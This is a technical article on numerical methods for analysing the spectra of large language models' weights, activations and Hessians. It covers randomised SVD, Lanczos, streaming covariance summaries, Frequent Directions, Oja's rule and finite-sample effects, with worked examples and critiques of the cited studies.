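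In *Low-Rank Compression of Pretrained Models via Randomized Subspace Iteration*, Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026) compared randomised and exact SVD on two pretrained image classifiers, VGG19 and the transformer ViT-B/32. On the largest VGG19 layer, which is 4,096 × 25,088, plain randomised SVD gave about twice the smallest possible spectral-norm error. One power iteration reduced this to about 1.3 times, and three reduced it to about 1.1. An exact SVD took 2.33 seconds on an A100 GPU. At rank 200, the randomised method was 76 times faster with one power iteration and 51 times faster with three. At rank 1,000, it was still about ten times faster. Plain randomised SVD did worse on a 768 × 3,072 layer of ViT-B/32, where its error at rank 500 was more than four times the smallest possible. Two or three power iterations kept the error below 1.2 times the smallest possible at every rank tested.

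He then replaced every linear layer in each model with a low-rank version and, without retraining, measured accuracy on ten classes of photographs. The table shows accuracy and the time needed to compress the whole model.

| Power iterations | VGG19, rank 20% of shorter side | ViT-B/32, rank 40% of shorter side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain randomised SVD) | 59.3%, 0.49 s | 16.8%, 0.71 s |
| 1 | 77.5%, 0.53 s | 74.1%, 0.75 s |
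| 2 | 78.4%, 0.57 s | 76.6%, 0.79 s |
| 3 | 78.6%, 0.61 s | 77.2%, 0.86 s |
| Original model | 82.6% | 90.6% |

The first power iteration brings most of the gain and adds less than 10% to the running time. But Pourkamali-Anaraki used no oversampling, so the plain method performed worse than it would have with the usual 5 or 10 extra samples. The models are also small image models, and language models could behave differently.

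The study also provides evidence against truncation. At rank 40%, a 768-wide layer keeps 308 directions, and the transformer still loses 13 points of accuracy. At 20%, or 154 directions, accuracy is 6.4% even after three power iterations. After that many iterations, the algorithm is probably close to the best approximation of that rank, so most of the lost accuracy must come from the discarded directions.

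Pourkamali-Anaraki also proves a bound that connects the two kinds of error. If only the output layer is approximated, no class probability changes by more than half the spectral-norm error times the Euclidean norm of the layer's input vector. For an input with norm 50, guaranteeing a change of at most ten percentage points requires a spectral-norm error of 0.004 or less, which is hard to meet for a matrix whose singular values decay slowly.

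### What it costs on one large matrix

In one layer of Kimi K2, nine experts process each token. The matrices through which they read from the residual stream, excluding their gates, form a 7,168 × 18,432 matrix $A$ when placed side by side. Finding its 256 leading directions with 32 extra samples and two power iterations requires six multiplications by $A$ or its transpose, five to build the sketch and one to form $B$. Each multiplication takes $2 \times 7{,}168 \times 18{,}432 \times 288 \approx 7.6 \times 10^{10}$ operations.

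| Method | Result | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised, two power iterations | 256 directions, approximate | 4.6 × 10¹¹, plus about 0.3 × 10¹¹ for the QR factorisations and small SVD |
| Gram matrix of the shorter side | all 7,168 singular values and output directions | about 4 × 10¹² |
| Exact thin SVD | all 7,168 directions on both sides | 1.3 × 10¹³ |

The last figure uses the same textbook operation count as the earlier estimate for a single expert. The randomised method needs about 27 times fewer operations than the exact SVD, but only about nine times fewer than the Gram-matrix method, which is the fairer comparison if some loss of precision in the small singular values is acceptable. For a single 7,168 × 2,048 expert, the advantage over the exact SVD shrinks to about sixfold. If running time falls in proportion, processing all of Kimi K2's experts would take about three GPU-hours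 instead of nineteen, a useful but modest saving.

Operation counts probably understate the benefit on GPUs. For the large VGG19 layer at rank 200 with one power iteration, they imply a speed-up of about 24, but Pourkamali-Anaraki measured 76. This is likely because the randomised method spends nearly all its time on large matrix multiplications, which GPUs perform close to their peak speed, while an exact SVD has many steps where the GPU must wait for data.

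Memory use falls too. In 32-bit numbers, the matrix takes up 528 MB, and the test matrix, sketch and small matrix add about 50 MB. The leading 256 left and 256 right singular vectors take up 26 MB, compared with over 700 MB for the full set.

If the matrix is too large for fast memory, reading it can take longer than the arithmetic. Randomised SVD with $q$ power iterations reads the matrix $2(q+1)$ times, or six times when $q = 2$. Halko and colleagues note that classical methods need a number of passes proportional to $k$, and that the randomised method has a single-pass variant for matrices whose singular values fall quickly.

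The method works well on a matrix split over several GPUs. If eight GPUs each hold 896 of the 7,168 rows, each can generate the same test matrix from a shared random seed and compute its own rows of the sketch without communicating. To orthonormalise the sketch, the GPUs can sum their 288 × 288 Gram matrices, which are only 0.3 MB each, though this shortcut loses some precision. Multiplying by the transpose requires more communication, because each GPU produces an 18,432 × 288 partial result of 21 MB and the GPUs must sum them. With two power iterations, they do this three times, which still moves far less data than gathering the half-gigabyte matrix in one place.

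The method is most useful when both sides of a matrix are long. The experts in one Kimi K2 layer, for example, have 786,432 inner coordinates, whose covariance is too large to handle exactly. If $X$ holds one token per row, the analyst can compute $X^{\top}X\Omega$ without forming the covariance, because each row $x$ (written as a column) adds $x(x^{\top}\Omega)$ to a running total. With 288 samples, that total takes up 0.9 GB. Each power iteration requires another pass over the tokens, and a final pass gives the small matrix to decompose. The method helps little with the residual stream, whose covariance is small and can be computed in one pass.

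### Truncated Lanczos

The main alternative is the Lanczos method, which is older and builds its subspace one vector at a time. For a symmetric matrix $A$ and a random starting vector $\omega$, it constructs perpendicular unit vectors that span

$$\omega,\; A\omega,\; A^2\omega,\; \dots,\; A^{j-1}\omega.$$

Restricting $A$ to this space gives a small matrix whose only non-zero entries are on or next to the diagonal. The largest eigenvalues of the small matrix approximate those of $A$, and its eigenvectors give the corresponding directions. The truncated version stops after a limited number of steps and keeps the leading directions. For a rectangular matrix, the algorithm alternates between $A$ and $A^{\top}$.

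Power iteration uses only the last product in such a sequence, whereas Lanczos uses all of them and can therefore be more accurate for the same number of operations. Halko and colleagues acknowledge this but prefer randomised methods for practical reasons. Rounding errors gradually destroy the orthogonality of the Lanczos vectors, so good software needs restarts and repeated corrections. Lanczos must also perform its multiplications in sequence, while a randomised method applies the matrix to all its test vectors at once.

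Finding 256 directions in the 7,168 × 18,432 matrix takes at least 256 Lanczos steps, each with two multiplications. This requires only about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, fewer than the randomised method, but it reads the matrix 512 times, or about 270 GB of data compared with 3 GB for the randomised method. Block versions reduce the number of reads by starting from several vectors. Lanczos is more attractive when the matrix is not stored in memory and the analyst can only multiply by it, as with the Hessian.

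### Reusing the last answer

When a matrix changes slowly, warm-started subspace iteration can use the directions found at one step as the test matrix for the next, instead of starting from a new random one. *Spectra* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a training optimizer. The optimizer tracks the strongest 1.5% of directions in the momentum, a running accumulation of gradients, and shrinks them so that they do not dominate the weight updates.

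At each training step, the optimizer multiplies the momentum matrix by the stored directions, orthonormalises the result with a QR factorisation, and multiplies the momentum matrix's transpose by that result. The lengths of the new columns are the estimated singular values, and the rescaled columns become the stored directions for the next step. By default, the optimizer runs one iteration per training step. On an H200 GPU, this took 1.8 milliseconds for a 4,096 × 14,336 matrix and just under one millisecond for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

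Such speeds would greatly reduce the compute needed to monitor a training run. Each of Kimi K2's 69,000 expert matrices has slightly fewer entries than a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. At a millisecond per matrix, updating the leading directions of all of them would take about 70 seconds. Doing so at each of 100,000 training steps would take about 1,900 GPU-hours, a thousandth of the estimate for exact decomposition.

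The evidence that one iteration is enough is weaker than it looks. Huang and colleagues report that the leading subspaces of consecutive gradients have a similarity above 0.98, but they measure it with the largest canonical correlation, which is the cosine of the angle between the best-matched pair of directions. Other directions could change a lot even when this value is high. They also found that additional iterations did not improve the trained model, but errors that don't harm training may still matter when analysing the model.

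A warm start will also miss a strong new direction that is at right angles to all the stored ones, because multiplying by the stored directions will not reveal it. A monitor should detect this kind of change. Adding a few fresh random vectors at each step would help, as would occasionally restarting from scratch.

### Sampling the text

Including fewer tokens also shrinks an activation matrix, along its other dimension. Cao and colleagues train language models with 4-bit numbers. Their method separates each matrix into a few dominant directions and a remainder with a much narrower range of values, which low-precision numbers can represent better. This requires frequent decompositions, but decomposing the full activations at every training step would take too much computation, so they apply randomised SVD to a random sample of about 1% of the text sequences.

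In LLaMA-3 8B, the dominant subspace from 1% of the sequences had an overlap of nearly 0.9 with the one from the full batch, measured as the average squared cosine of the angles between the two subspaces. For a subspace of 61 directions, an overlap of 0.9 could mean that all of them are off by about 18 degrees, or that 55 match perfectly and 6 are missing. The final loss was only slightly higher, at 2.45 compared with 2.44 when the team decomposed the full batch.

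The sample consists of whole sequences, and neighbouring tokens in a text resemble one another, so the result does not apply directly to 1% of tokens drawn individually. Cao and colleagues measured only the effect of sampling sequences. For the random projection of the coordinates, they rely on the theory of randomised SVD and on a theorem that bounds how far a subspace can rotate. The bound is inversely proportional to the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped, so it is of little use when the spectrum has no clear gap.

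Sampling is a greater concern for analyzing a model than for optimizing one. Directions that matter only in rare kinds of text, such as code in a particular programming language or writing about a rare disease, may be almost absent from a 1% sample.

### Whether the leading directions are the interesting ones

Experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that the leading singular directions of a language model's gradients carry grammar and frequent words, while the tail carries more specific meanings. When they reduced the weight of frequent tokens in the loss for Qwen3-0.6B, the largest singular value of the gradients fell by more than 25%, while the tail barely changed. Shuffling the words within each sentence increased the leading singular values by up to 75%, again with little effect on the tail. Weights or activations may be organised differently, but if the same holds for activations,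 a few hundred leading directions would describe a model's grammar well and its factual knowledge poorly.

Interpretability studies that look at the whole spectrum also have less use for truncation. Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, ask how each transformer layer transforms its input. They run 2,000 text sequences through a model, stack the activations before and after a layer as $H_i$ and $H_{i+1}$, subtract the averages, and find the matrix $T_i$ that best maps one to the other:

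$$T_i = \tilde{H}_i^{+}\,\tilde{H}_{i+1}.$$

Here $\tilde{H}_i^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the least-squares solution. They then compute a full SVD of the $d \times d$ matrix $T_i$ and summarise its singular values. One of their summaries, also called effective rank, counts the singular values above a set fraction of the largest. In GPT-2, it falls from 740 in layer 1 to 323 in layer 3, then climbs to 756 in the last layer. It fell and recovered similarly in two other models that generate text, but stayed high throughout in RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions. However, the count depends heavily on the threshold, ranging from 64 to 507 for layer 3.

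None of this uses a randomised or truncated decomposition. Fu and colleagues tried truncated SVD for estimating the map, but it raised the reconstruction error from 0.0007 to 0.4365 and took 2.77 seconds instead of 1.59. The models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, so exact methods needed little compute anyway. Even at Kimi K2's width, decomposing one such map exactly would take only about 10¹³ operations. Keeping only 256 directions would also have capped every layer's effective rank at 256, and the fall and recovery in GPT-2 would have disappeared.

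## The case for running summaries of activations

The covariance of Kimi K2's residual stream takes up 0.2 GB, which is small enough to decompose exactly, without truncation or random projection. The activations used to compute it take up 43 TB, but an analyst who wants only the spectrum doesn't have to store them. As the model produces each batch, the analyst uses it to update a small summary and then deletes the batch.

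### One pass for the mean and covariance

The summary holds the number of tokens $n$, their mean $m$, and the scatter matrix $M = \sum_i (x_i - m)(x_i - m)^{\top}$. Dividing $M$ by $n-1$ gives the covariance. Suppose an analyst has these totals for the tokens so far, group $A$, and for a new batch, group $B$. The combined mean $m$ differs from both group means, so the scatter has to be measured again from a new centre. The deviations in $A$ from $m_A$ sum to zero, which removes the cross terms, and the scatter of $A$ around $m$ is $M_A + n_A(m_A - m)(m_A - m)^{\top}$. The same holds for $B$. Adding the two gives

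$$\delta = m_B - m_A, \qquad m = m_A + \frac{n_B}{n}\,\delta, \qquad M = M_A + M_B + \frac{n_A n_B}{n}\,\delta\delta^{\top}.$$

For a single coordinate, let $A$ contain the values 1 and 3 (mean 2, scatter 2) and $B$ the values 6, 8 and 10 (mean 8, scatter 8). The formula gives $2 + 8 + \frac{6}{5} \times 36 = 53.2$, which equals the scatter of all five values around their mean of 5.6.

The formula also merges results from several GPUs. Each GPU summarises its own share of the text, and the merged result matches that of a single pass, apart from rounding. The GPU that computes the activations can also accumulate the summary, so only the finished 0.2 GB has to leave it.

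Summaries for all 61 layers of Kimi K2 take 12.5 GB in 32-bit numbers and 25 GB in 64-bit numbers. Updating one layer's summary takes about $2d^2 \approx 10^8$ operations per token, while running the model takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁰. Summarizing one layer therefore adds about 0.2% to the arithmetic, and summarizing all 61 adds about 10%. Exploiting the symmetry of the matrix would halve both figures.

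The model changes during training, so activations from old tokens no longer describe it. *Randomized Matrix Sketching for Neural Network Training and Gradient Monitoring* (2025) handles this with an exponential moving average of activation sketches, in which each update multiplies the old contents by a factor $\beta$. This limits the effective sample size, however long the run. With $\beta = 0.99$, the average is about as noisy as one over 199 equally weighted batches.

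### Numerical hazards

A long sum in low precision eventually stops growing. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, has eight significant binary digits, so a running total of ones stalls at 256 because 257 rounds back to 256. A 32-bit total stalls at about 16.8 million, far short of three billion tokens. Summing each batch in 32-bit numbers and adding the result to a 64-bit total is safe. *LoGRA* (2026), a method for training language models with compressed gradients, also adds up the contributions of small batches in 32-bit numbers.

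The textbook shortcut for variance, the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, has a different problem because it can subtract two large, nearly equal numbers. If a coordinate has mean 1,000 and variance 1, the mean of its squares is 1,000,001. Near that value, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.06 apart, so rounding the two terms can by itself make the computed variance several per cent off. The merging formula avoids this by subtracting a mean before squaring.

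Massive activations can distort measures of effective rank even in exact arithmetic. In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, usually at particular tokens such as the first in a text. Suppose all 7,168 coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, except that one of them jumps to 1,000 for one token in a thousand. That coordinate's variance rises to 1,000, which lowers the participation ratio from 7,168 to 66 and the entropy effective rank to about 3,500, though the other coordinates are unchanged.

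An analyst can delete the problematic coordinate's row and column from the covariance afterwards, but can't remove the problematic tokens once they have been merged with the others. It therefore makes sense to keep separate totals for the first position in each text and for all other positions. The merging formula can combine them later.

### Frequent Directions for very wide activations

The experts in one Kimi K2 layer together have 786,432 inner coordinates, so even the covariance is too large to keep. *Simple and Deterministic Matrix Sketching* (Liberty, 2012) introduced Frequent Directions, which instead keeps a matrix $B$ with only $\ell$ rows. With 512 rows, $B$ takes up 1.6 GB.

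The method adapts an old algorithm for finding the commonest items in a stream with too few counters, which lowers all the counters together whenever it runs out. Ghashami, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Frequent Directions*, give the version for vectors. The last row of $B$ is always empty. For each new activation, the algorithm

1. writes the activation into the empty row,
2. computes the SVD of $B$,
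3. subtracts the smallest squared singular value, $\sigma_\ell^2$, from all the squared singular values, and
4. rebuilds $B$ from the reduced values and their directions, which empties the last row again.

The table follows four activations with three coordinates each, using $\ell = 2$. Only one row of the sketch is occupied between steps.

| New activation | Squared singular values | Subtracted | Sketch afterwards |
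|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 5, 0 | 0 | (2, 1, 0) |
| (1, 2, 0) | 9, 1 | 1 | (2, 2, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1) | 8, 1 | 1 | (1.87, 1.87, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | 9, 0 | 0 | (2.12, 2.12, 0) |

The full data have squared singular values 11, 1 and 1, with (1, 1, 0) as the leading direction. The sketch recovers this direction exactly, but with a squared singular value of 9 instead of 11, because the algorithm subtracted a total of 2.

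That total, $\Delta$, limits the error in every direction. Each subtraction of $\sigma_\ell^2$ lowers the strength of any one direction by at most $\sigma_\ell^2$, but lowers the summed strength of the sketch by $\ell$ times as much. The sketch therefore loses at least $\ell\Delta$ overall. At most $k\Delta$ of this can come from the $k$ leading directions of the data, and the rest cannot exceed the strength the data had outside them. If $A$ is the full activation matrix and $A_k$ its best rank-$k$ approximation, then $\ell\Delta \le k\Delta + \lVert A - A_k\rVert_F^2$, and for every unit vector $x$

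$$0 \;\le\; \lVert Ax\rVert^2 - \lVert Bx\rVert^2 \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; \frac{\lVert A - A_k\rVert_F^2}{\ell - k} \qquad \text{for any } k < \ell.$$

In the example, $k=1$ gives an error limit of 2, and the error along the leading direction equals that limit. This guarantee is deterministic, unlike those for randomised SVD. The analyst can also record $\Delta$ during the run, which gives the worst possible error without another pass over the data.

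Ghashami and colleagues reduce the computation by doubling the sketch to $2\ell$ rows and running an SVD only when it is full. They also show that sketches from several machines can be merged by stacking them and running the algorithm on the result, and that no method with this guarantee can use substantially less memory. The sketch describes uncentred data, but the merging formula can be used to correct for this by inserting each batch with its own mean subtracted, followed by one extra row, $\sqrt{n_An_B/n}\;\delta$.

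The method loses the tail of the spectrum. All but $\ell$ of the estimated singular values are zero and the rest are too small, so an entropy effective rank computed from the sketch means little. The participation ratio is also inaccurate. In the example it comes out as 2.09 instead of 1.37, even with the exact total variance, which takes one extra number to track. On a flat spectrum 7,168 wide, the best guarantee for 512 rows allows an error of up to 14 times the true strength of each direction, so the guarantee is useless in that case.

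The number of rows needed for language data is uncertain. *Efficient Preconditioned Optimization Methods with Frequent Directions* (2026) sketches gradients during training. In its GPT-2 tests, larger sketches improved results until the sketching ratio reached about 0.2. A ratio of 0.1 was enough for image classification, and the paper conjectures that language gradients have a higher effective rank. If activations 7,168 wide also needed a fifth as many rows as coordinates, the faster version would use 40% of the memory of the full covariance, a saving that would hardly justify losing the tail. The sketch makes more sense at 786,432 coordinates, where the full covariance is not an option.

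### Oja's rule

Streaming PCA in the style of Erkki Oja's 1982 rule uses even less memory. It keeps a current guess $w$ for the leading direction and nudges it towards each activation, in proportion to how much the two already agree:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,x\,(x^{\top}w), \qquad \text{then rescale } w \text{ to length 1}.$$

If $w = (1, 0)$, the step size $\eta$ is 0.1 and the activation is $(1, 1)$, the new guess is about $(0.996, 0.091)$. For $k$ directions, the analyst updates $k$ vectors and makes them perpendicular again after each step or every few steps.

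The rule needs no SVD or spare row, but the analyst has to choose $\eta$. A large step size keeps the estimate fluctuating indefinitely, and a small one makes it move slowly, especially when neighbouring eigenvalues are close. The result also depends on the order of the text, and a single massive activation can turn $w$ almost entirely toward its own direction. The rule gives no eigenvalues unless the analyst tracks the variance along each direction separately, and it provides no running error bound like $\Delta$.

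*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) compares these methods while training a network on a series of tasks. Using twice as many rows as directions wanted, Frequent Directions captured 99.966% of the energy in the leading subspace, compared with 99.972% for the full covariance and 95.8% for Oja's rule. This favours Frequent Directions, but the tests show only that it recovers a low-dimensional subspace well, which is the easy case for a sketch.

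### How many tokens a spectrum needs

A covariance computed from too few tokens has a misleading spectrum, however precise the arithmetic. The clearest case is pure noise: $d$ independent coordinates, each with variance 1. Every true eigenvalue is 1, but chance correlations in $N$ tokens spread the measured ones out. Random matrix theory shows that for large $d$ and $N$ they fill the range

$$\left(1 - \sqrt{c}\right)^2 \;\text{ to }\; \left(1 + \sqrt{c}\right)^2, \qquad c = d/N \le 1,$$

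whose ends are called the Marchenko-Pastur edges. The measured eigenvalues still average 1, but their squares average $1 + c$, so the participation ratio drops from $d$ to $d/(1+c)$. For a width of 7,168, this gives:

| Tokens | Measured eigenvalues of pure noise | Measured participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.115 to 2.76 | 4,990 |
| 100,000 | 0.54 to 1.61 | 6,690 |
| 1 million | 0.84 to 1.18 | 7,120 |
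| 3 billion | 0.997 to 1.003 | 7,168 |

With 16,384 tokens, the largest eigenvalue is 24 times the smallest, and someone who did not know the data were noise could easily mistake the top directions for features. The entropy effective rank, about 5,760, is also too low.

Real directions can disappear into this spread. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (Huang, Fang et al., 2026) applies a known theorem that a direction separates from noise of variance 1 only if its variance exceeds $1 + \sqrt{c}$. This threshold is 1.66 with 16,384 tokens and 1.08 with a million. Even above the threshold, the measured variance is inflated. With 16,384 tokens, a true variance of 2 is measured as about 2.9. The paper also proves that rounding values to very few bits adds a noise floor that raises the stable rank, so activations rounded this way can appear to use more dimensions than they do.

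Ettori's EigenTrack system follows activation spectra as a model generates text. It measures how far the spectra depart from a baseline, the Marchenko-Pastur distribution, and feeds this and other spectral statistics to a small classifier that flags hallucinations. Real activations are correlated and their variances differ, so some departure from the baseline is normal and only changes in it can be informative.

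The bias in the participation ratio depends less on the width than on the dimension being measured. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive a rule that, when the analyst observes every coordinate, becomes

$$\frac{1}{\text{measured ratio}} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{\text{true ratio}}.$$

With 16,384 tokens, a layer with a true participation ratio of 100 would have a measured ratio of 99.4, which is close enough for most purposes. The rule assumes that all activation vectors have about the same length and that the tokens are independent.

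Tokens from the same text are not independent, because they share a topic, a language and a style. Suppose each text contributes $g$ tokens, and a random vector they share accounts for a fraction $\rho$ of their variance. By the same algebra, $N$ in the rule becomes $N/(1 + (g-1)\rho^2)$. With 32 texts of 512 tokens and $\rho = 0.3$, the 16,384 tokens count as about 350 independent ones, and the participation ratio of otherwise pure noise is about 330 instead of 4,990. It is therefore much better to take a few tokens from each of many texts than to take every token from a few texts.

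Chun and colleagues also offer a correction. The squared eigenvalues add up to the squared dot products between all pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself, and these self-pairs cause the bias. Their estimator leaves them out. For activations with mean zero, the version that corrects only for the choice of tokens is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2\right)^2 - \sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^4}{\left\lVert \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}\right\rVert_F^2 - \sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^4}.$$

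The correction suits a running summary because it adds only one number, the sum of fourth powers. If the mean of the activations is unknown, it also needs one more vector of totals, $\sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2 x_i$. The researchers tested the correction on Llama 3, using the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. As they reduced the number of sentences, the uncorrected ratio fell while the corrected one hardly changed.

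Using one token per sentence also avoided the problem of correlated tokens. To correct a summary of whole texts for this correlation, an analyst would have to leave out every pair of tokens from the same text, which requires computing the dot products within each text before discarding that text. The correction also gives only the participation ratio, not the corrected eigenvalues or the entropy effective rank.

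### Covariance spectra of language models

Two studies show what researchers can learn from these small matrices. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) studied how the number of dimensions a feed-forward network uses changes with its width. They trained LLaMA-style models of three sizes, labelled 70, 130 and 250 million parameters, with eight inner widths from one to eight times the model's width. At intervals during training, they computed the covariance of the inner activations over one small batch. They fitted power laws relating the dimension count to the inner width, where an exponent of 1 means proportional growth.

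| Model | Exponent, entropy effective rank | Exponent, participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.88 ± 0.49 | 0.45 ± 0.78 |
| 130M | 1.07 ± 0.29 | 0.60 ± 0.41 |
| 250M | 0.87 ± 0.35 | 0.41 ± 0.67 |

Jha and Reagen conclude that extra width mostly adds directions with little variance, while the dominant ones saturate early. Their data support the first claim better than the second. For the smallest and largest models, the interval for the participation ratio's growth exponent includes both 0 and 1, so the data are consistent with both no growth and growth proportional to width. In the 250M model, the ratio was 65 at twice the model's width, 23 at six times and 80 at eight times, which looks more like noise than saturation. The directions with little variance may also be useful, since the 250M model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) kept falling as the width increased, from 26.7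 at the narrowest width to 22.5 at six times that width.

In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) measured much larger samples. They trained GPT-2-style models with 12, 36 and 48 layers, the largest with 3.57 billion parameters, using several batch sizes for each design. For most of the 12-layer models, they computed each covariance from 512 sequences of 65,536 tokens, a total of 33.5 million tokens. At a width of 768, storing those activations as 16-bit numbers would take 52 GB per layer and checkpoint, compared with 2.4 MB for the covariance.

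Models that reached the same loss with different batch sizes had clearly different spectra. In a check with three random seeds, the spectra differed far less between seeds than between batch sizes. The shape of the tail early in training also predicted how efficiently a model would learn. Liu and colleagues measured this shape by fitting a power law to eigenvalues 100 to 200 in the 12-layer models and to later ranges in the deeper ones. Within a design, the batch sizes with flatter tails needed fewer tokens to reach the target loss, with an average rank correlation of 0.97 for the 12-layer models and 0.95 for the deeper ones.

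These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each one ranks at most six batch sizes, and four points would fall in perfect order by chance one time in 24. The researchers also chose the range of eigenvalues according to model size and used the deepest layer they had saved. In the 36-layer models, the early and middle layers gave weak or contradictory signals. The result would be more convincing if the same choices predicted the best batch size for a new design.

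The study does provide evidence against truncation. In the 48-layer models, which are 1,600 wide, the predictive signal came from eigenvalues 400 to 800. A sketch that kept only a few hundred directions would have missed it, and the full covariance takes up just 10 MB.

### What a covariance cannot recover

A feature can be obvious in individual activations but nearly invisible in their covariance. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 30 to one token in 100,000, in a direction where activations otherwise have variance 1. It stands out by 30 standard deviations on those tokens, but adds only 0.009 to the variance in that direction. With a million tokens at width 7,168, this is about a tenth of the added variance needed to distinguish the feature from pure noise in the covariance spectrum. Three billion tokens would be enough if the rest of the spectrum were pure noise, but in a real spectrum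 hundreds of other directions may have nearly the same variance, and the eigenvectors would mix the feature's direction with those.

Covariance also misses all structure except pairwise linear correlation. Activations spread evenly around a circle have the same covariance as a round cloud with the same variance. So do three features that point 120 degrees apart in a plane, each active for a third of the tokens. The variance is the same in every direction in that plane, so the eigenvectors of the covariance don't reveal the three features.

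The summary also doesn't link back to the text. If a principal component looks interesting, the analyst has to run the model again to find the passages that activate it. *SAGE* (2025), a method for choosing training examples, has the same limitation with gradients. It builds a Frequent Directions sketch in one pass, then needs a second pass to score individual examples. An analyst also can't split a finished covariance into code and prose, or English and Chinese, without having kept separate totals from the start. Ten categories would take up a manageable 2 GB per site, but the analyst has to choose them in advance.

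Keeping a random sample of activations alongside the summary partly solves this problem. The activations for 100,000 tokens at one site of Kimi K2 take up 1.4 GB. That sample is large enough to check for circles and clusters and to find example texts for the common directions, but the feature that appears in one token in 100,000 would turn up in it only about once.

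## The case for estimating a spectrum without forming the matrix

A running summary works only if it fits in memory, and the Hessian of a large model does not. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector is much easier than storing it, because each product takes about as much work as a few gradient computations and has only one entry per model parameter. On this view, the analyst should treat the Hessian as a procedure that turns one vector into another, and estimate the spectrum from a small number of these products.

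### Hessian-vector products

The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient of the loss changes as the weights move in direction $v$. In 1994, Barak Pearlmutter published an exact way to compute it. The software computes the gradient $g$, takes its dot product with $v$, and differentiates the result with respect to the weights. Because $v$ is constant, this gives $\nabla(g^{\top}v) = Hv$. For the loss $x^2y$ at the point $(1, 2)$, the gradient is $(2xy,\ x^2)$. With $v = (1, 1)$, the dot product is $2xy + x^2$, and its gradient is $(2y + 2x,\ 2x) = (6, 2)$. Multiplying $v$ by the full matrix of second derivatives, with rows (4, 2) and (2, 0), gives the same answer.

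The second differentiation needs a record of how the software computed the first gradient. Large models are usually trained with fully sharded data parallelism, which splits the parameters among GPUs. Granziol (2025) explains in *HessFormer* that the software for this method discards the record when the GPUs exchange gradients. HessFormer preserves the record by placing whole layers on different GPUs. But only one GPU works at a time, so with eight GPUs, seven are always idle.

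Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, avoid the second differentiation by comparing two ordinary gradients:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + \varepsilon v) - \nabla L(\theta - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

Each GPU adds $\varepsilon v$ to its own share of the weights, and the GPUs compute a gradient together. Each then subtracts $2\varepsilon v$, and they compute a second gradient. A Hessian-vector product therefore takes two gradient passes and almost no extra communication.

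A large step size $\varepsilon$ gives the average curvature over a stretch of the loss surface instead of the curvature at one point, and this error grows as $\varepsilon^2$. A small step makes the two gradients nearly equal, so subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error, which grows as $1/\varepsilon$. The total error is smallest when $\varepsilon$ is near the cube root of the machine precision. By this rule, Granziol and Juarev recommend steps of $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ in 32-bit arithmetic, with errors around $10^{-5}$, and a step of about 0.1 in bfloat16, with errors around $10^{-2}$.

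The rule assumes that the gradient and the higher derivatives of the loss have similar magnitudes. In the researchers' own tests on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, isolated large eigenvalues appeared at steps of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ but disappeared at $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$. The upper end of the recommended range therefore failed, so an analyst should choose the step size by trial and error for each model.

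On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight GPUs, the new method took 22 seconds on average with a batch size of 80, while HessFormer took 90 seconds with a batch size of 32. If each time covers a single batch, the new method is about ten times faster per text sequence. If both runs processed the same amount of text, it is about four times faster. Adding a second eight-GPU machine made the method 1.8 times faster. The paper's comparison with earlier work lists the method's scale as more than a trillion parameters, but the largest model in the experiments has 120 billion.

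### From products to a spectrum

A random vector of length 1 overlaps a little with every eigenvector of the Hessian. If the vector is $v$ and the eigenvectors are $u_i$, the squared overlaps $(v^{\top}u_i)^2$ sum to 1, and each averages $1/P$ for a model with $P$ parameters. Giving each eigenvalue its squared overlap as a weight therefore produces, on average, the histogram of the whole spectrum. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature approximates this weighted histogram from $m$ products:

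1. Draw a random vector, called a probe, and scale it to length 1. This is $q_1$.
2. Compute $z = Hq_j$ and record $\alpha_j = q_j^{\top}z$.
3. Subtract from $z$ its components along $q_j$ and $q_{j-1}$. Record the length of the remainder as $\beta_j$, and divide the remainder by it to get $q_{j+1}$.
4. After $m$ rounds of steps 2 and 3, build an $m \times m$ matrix $T$ with the $\alpha_j$ on the diagonal and the first $m-1$ of the $\beta_j$ on either side of it. Such a matrix is called tridiagonal.
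5. Decompose $T$. Its eigenvalues, called Ritz values, are the positions of $m$ spikes, and the squared first entry of each eigenvector is the height of the spike.
6. Repeat with other probes if needed, average the results, and widen each spike into a narrow bump to draw a smooth density.

The first five steps are the same Lanczos method used to find leading directions, but here the analyst also uses the weights. The spikes match the first $2m-1$ moments of the weighted histogram (its mean, mean square, mean cube and so on).

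A matrix with eigenvalues 4, 1, 1 and 0 is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose the probe overlaps equally with all four eigenvectors. Two rounds give

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.83 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose Ritz values are 3.81 with weight 0.30 and 0.53 with weight 0.70. The true histogram has a quarter of its weight at 4, half at 1 and a quarter at 0. The estimate has the right mean (1.5), mean square (4.5) and mean cube (16.5), but it has merged the two lower groups into one spike and pulled the largest eigenvalue down. A third round would separate the groups and give the exact answer, because there are only three distinct eigenvalues.

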